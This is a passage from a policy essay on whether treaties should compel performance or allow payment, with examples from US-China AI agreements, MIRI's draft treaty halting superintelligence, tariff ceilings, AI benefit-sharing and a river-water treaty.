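Despite these drawbacks, compelled performance could make possible agreements that both sides want but cannot otherwise trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that deters the United States today might become trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger, and that a sincere government may lose an election, or change its mind once it could dominate everyone else.

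Public promises help only if even an aggressive government would lose more by breaking them than it expects to gain. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make an attack on a rival's survival difficult or impossible. Using an outside enforcer would be one such step. They add that rivals may need much less reassurance if they doubt that anyone could become dominant enough to threaten their survival. An imperfect enforcer might then be enough to prevent a war.

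Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates how much such a deal could be worth. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would then be indifferent between the gamble and receiving 100 units for certain, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

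The opportunity lasts only until one country's chance of winning rises above about 92 per cent, when, on these assumptions, it would rather gamble than split evenly. Before then, both countries have a strong reason to settle quickly, which may offset the incentive to hold out that Fearon described. But they would have to rely on an untested enforcer. Forethought suggests that they could build one together, as an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to the terms, and is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of methods would work.

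### Ways out of a binding promise

A treaty can let the promisor pay a stated price instead of performing. Private equity firms often buy companies on similar terms. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Private Equity Buyer/Public Target M&A Deal Study* (2018), about 68 per cent of the deals it reviewed from 2015 to 2017 let the target compel the purchase only if the buyer's closing conditions had been met and its loans were available. The target's other protection was a reverse termination fee, a fixed sum the buyer pays if it fails to complete the purchase.

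With a stated price, the enforcer does not have to value anything and the states do not have to bargain in July. However, a fixed price of $150 million would more than compensate the downstream state in a summer when the water is worth $120 million to it, but would be far too low in one when going without costs it $2 billion. Inflation would also erode the price's value. At 3 per cent a year, $150 million in the treaty's thirtieth year would buy only what $62 million buys today. The states could link the price to inflation and suspend the option when downstream rainfall is very low.

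An expiry date limits the harm of a bad agreement and gives parties less reason to hold out for better terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly, according to Forethought, because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whichever state is stronger at renewal can demand better terms. If both states expect this, they may race to become stronger before then, and the first agreement may collapse.

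A notice requirement lets a state decide to leave a treaty but delays its exit. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An enforcer limited to voluntary agreements could do little about a state that prepares within the treaty's rules, leaves lawfully and then builds a nuclear weapon.

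A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, tries to close this gap. MIRI's *Summary* explains that a state could leave the treaty but would have to give twelve months' notice. During that time, the state would have to cooperate, and the treaty's governing bodies could make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, which the treaty forbids.

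States could also allow compulsion only for duties they list. The river treaty might let the enforcer release water and read the gauge, and provide only money compensation for other breaches, such as late reports on reservoir levels. The enforcer would then have fewer duties to carry out and fewer chances to misread one. But the negotiators would have to guess which duties will matter most in twenty years, and either state could object to a long list.

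Forethought proposes three further guardrails, mainly for deals between individuals over wealth that AI may create. People would have to show they understood a deal before making it. An impartial body could void a deal if someone had seriously misjudged it, given what they could have known at the time. Nobody could stake more than a fixed share of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent.

The test of understanding is hard to apply to a state because it is unclear whether the minister, the parliament or the voters should take it. Voiding bad deals is more promising, but a judge has to distinguish misjudgment from regret, and every government that wants to break a treaty will claim it misjudged.

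A cap works well in Forethought's example of the two powers. Suppose the winner owes the loser only 10 per cent of its 10,000 units. The winner keeps 9,000, and the loser ends up with about 1,000. Each country would value that prospect as much as 3,000 units for certain, which is 30 times the value of no deal and 60 per cent of the value of an even split. Even a small share provides most of the benefit because the loser would otherwise have almost nothing. The winner would also gain less by breaking the deal, since it would owe 1,000 units rather than 5,000.

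### Four questions about a promise

The best default depends on the promise. Compulsion has the advantage when a breach cannot be undone, when no substitute is for sale, or when no sum could make up for the loss. It is risky when the terms are vague, because the enforcer would be deciding what to compel. If a breach would hurt people with no claim under the treaty, that is a reason to compel performance, but if performance would hurt them, as with the oil exporters' promise, the enforcer should not compel it at all.

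| Promise | Can a breach be undone? | Does breach harm outsiders? | Are the terms clear? | Can money buy a substitute? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on superintelligence | Perhaps never | Possibly everyone | Computing limits yes, research limits no | No | Compel the clear duties |
| Tariff ceiling | Mostly | Some | Yes | Usually | Payment |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | Usually, with interest | Sometimes | Depends on the formula | Yes, if the promise is of money | Compel transfers under a clear formula |
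| River treaty | Not within the season | Farmers and towns | Yes | Rarely in a dry year | Compel, with a limited buy-out |

The halt in MIRI's draft treaty would begin as an agreement between the United States and China. It would require monitoring of any AI training that uses more than 10^22 calculations and ban training that uses more than 10^24. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. If the treaty's council confirmed a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. As a last resort, states could attack a facility.

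MIRI thinks superintelligence built by present methods would most likely be catastrophic. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that nobody can be allowed to build it "even once". Many people think the danger is much smaller, but even then money is the wrong remedy, because a state that paid to continue would still put everyone else at risk. Compelling states to halt could also do harm. If the danger turns out to be small, they can lift the halt, but they cannot bring back people who died for lack of a treatment that AI would have found.

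The computing limits are clear enough for an enforcer to compel compliance, although *If Anyone Builds It* describes its numbers as guesses. MIRI's draft also restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". An enforcer applying that phrase would decide which papers scientists may write, so experts from both countries should make those decisions, as the draft proposes.

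The treaty would also forbid the states to build the AI enforcer, because the enforcer is a superintelligence. Unless one already existed, they would have to rely on inspectors, chip tracking and threats against each other, and enforcement would be neither free nor precise. An AI enforcer could police a ban on further superintelligences, but someone would first have to take the risk of building it.

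Payment is the better default when a state breaks a promise to cap a tariff, and the WTO's limits on retaliation already partly reflect this. Suppose a state has promised to keep its steel tariff at or below 10 per cent but raises it to 25, and its neighbour's exporters lose $50 million a year. They can sell some of the steel elsewhere, and the state can lower the tariff again later. The state's own manufacturers pay more for steel and receive no compensation, but they can at least campaign against the government that raised the tariff. The enforcer should collect compensation from the first day of the breach, which WTO rules do not require. A country that sells one crop to one market may be an exception, because its farmers could be out of business before the money reaches them.

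**Sharing benefits.** Suppose a country that leads in AI promises poorer countries 2 per cent of its tax revenue from AI companies for fifty years. Because the promise is to pay money, the two remedies are almost the same, as with a loan. The hard part is collecting from a state that may have become far stronger than everyone else. The country cannot deposit the money in advance because, as Forethought notes, escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet. The enforcer would have to take each year's share as the revenue arrived, using a definition of AI revenue that companies could not easily get around. A promise to "share the benefits fairly" would in effect let the enforcer set the country's tax policy. If the country promises medicine instead of money, delay can lead to deaths, so compelling performance becomes more important.

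The deal Forethought describes between the United States and China also shares benefits, but it might divide resources in space that belong to nobody. Other countries would have no say in it, so the enforcer should not uphold the deal against them.

**The river treaty.** The answers in the table favour compelling the release, but the treaty could still let the upstream state keep some of the water in summers when it is worth more there. The enforcer would release the 100 million cubic metres that the downstream towns need for drinking, except in droughts so severe that the upstream capital runs short too. The upstream state could buy out the other 400 million at a price linked to inflation, unless downstream rainfall had fallen below an agreed level. It would have to give notice in the spring so that downstream farmers could plant crops that need less water, which would reduce the loss the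 price has to cover.
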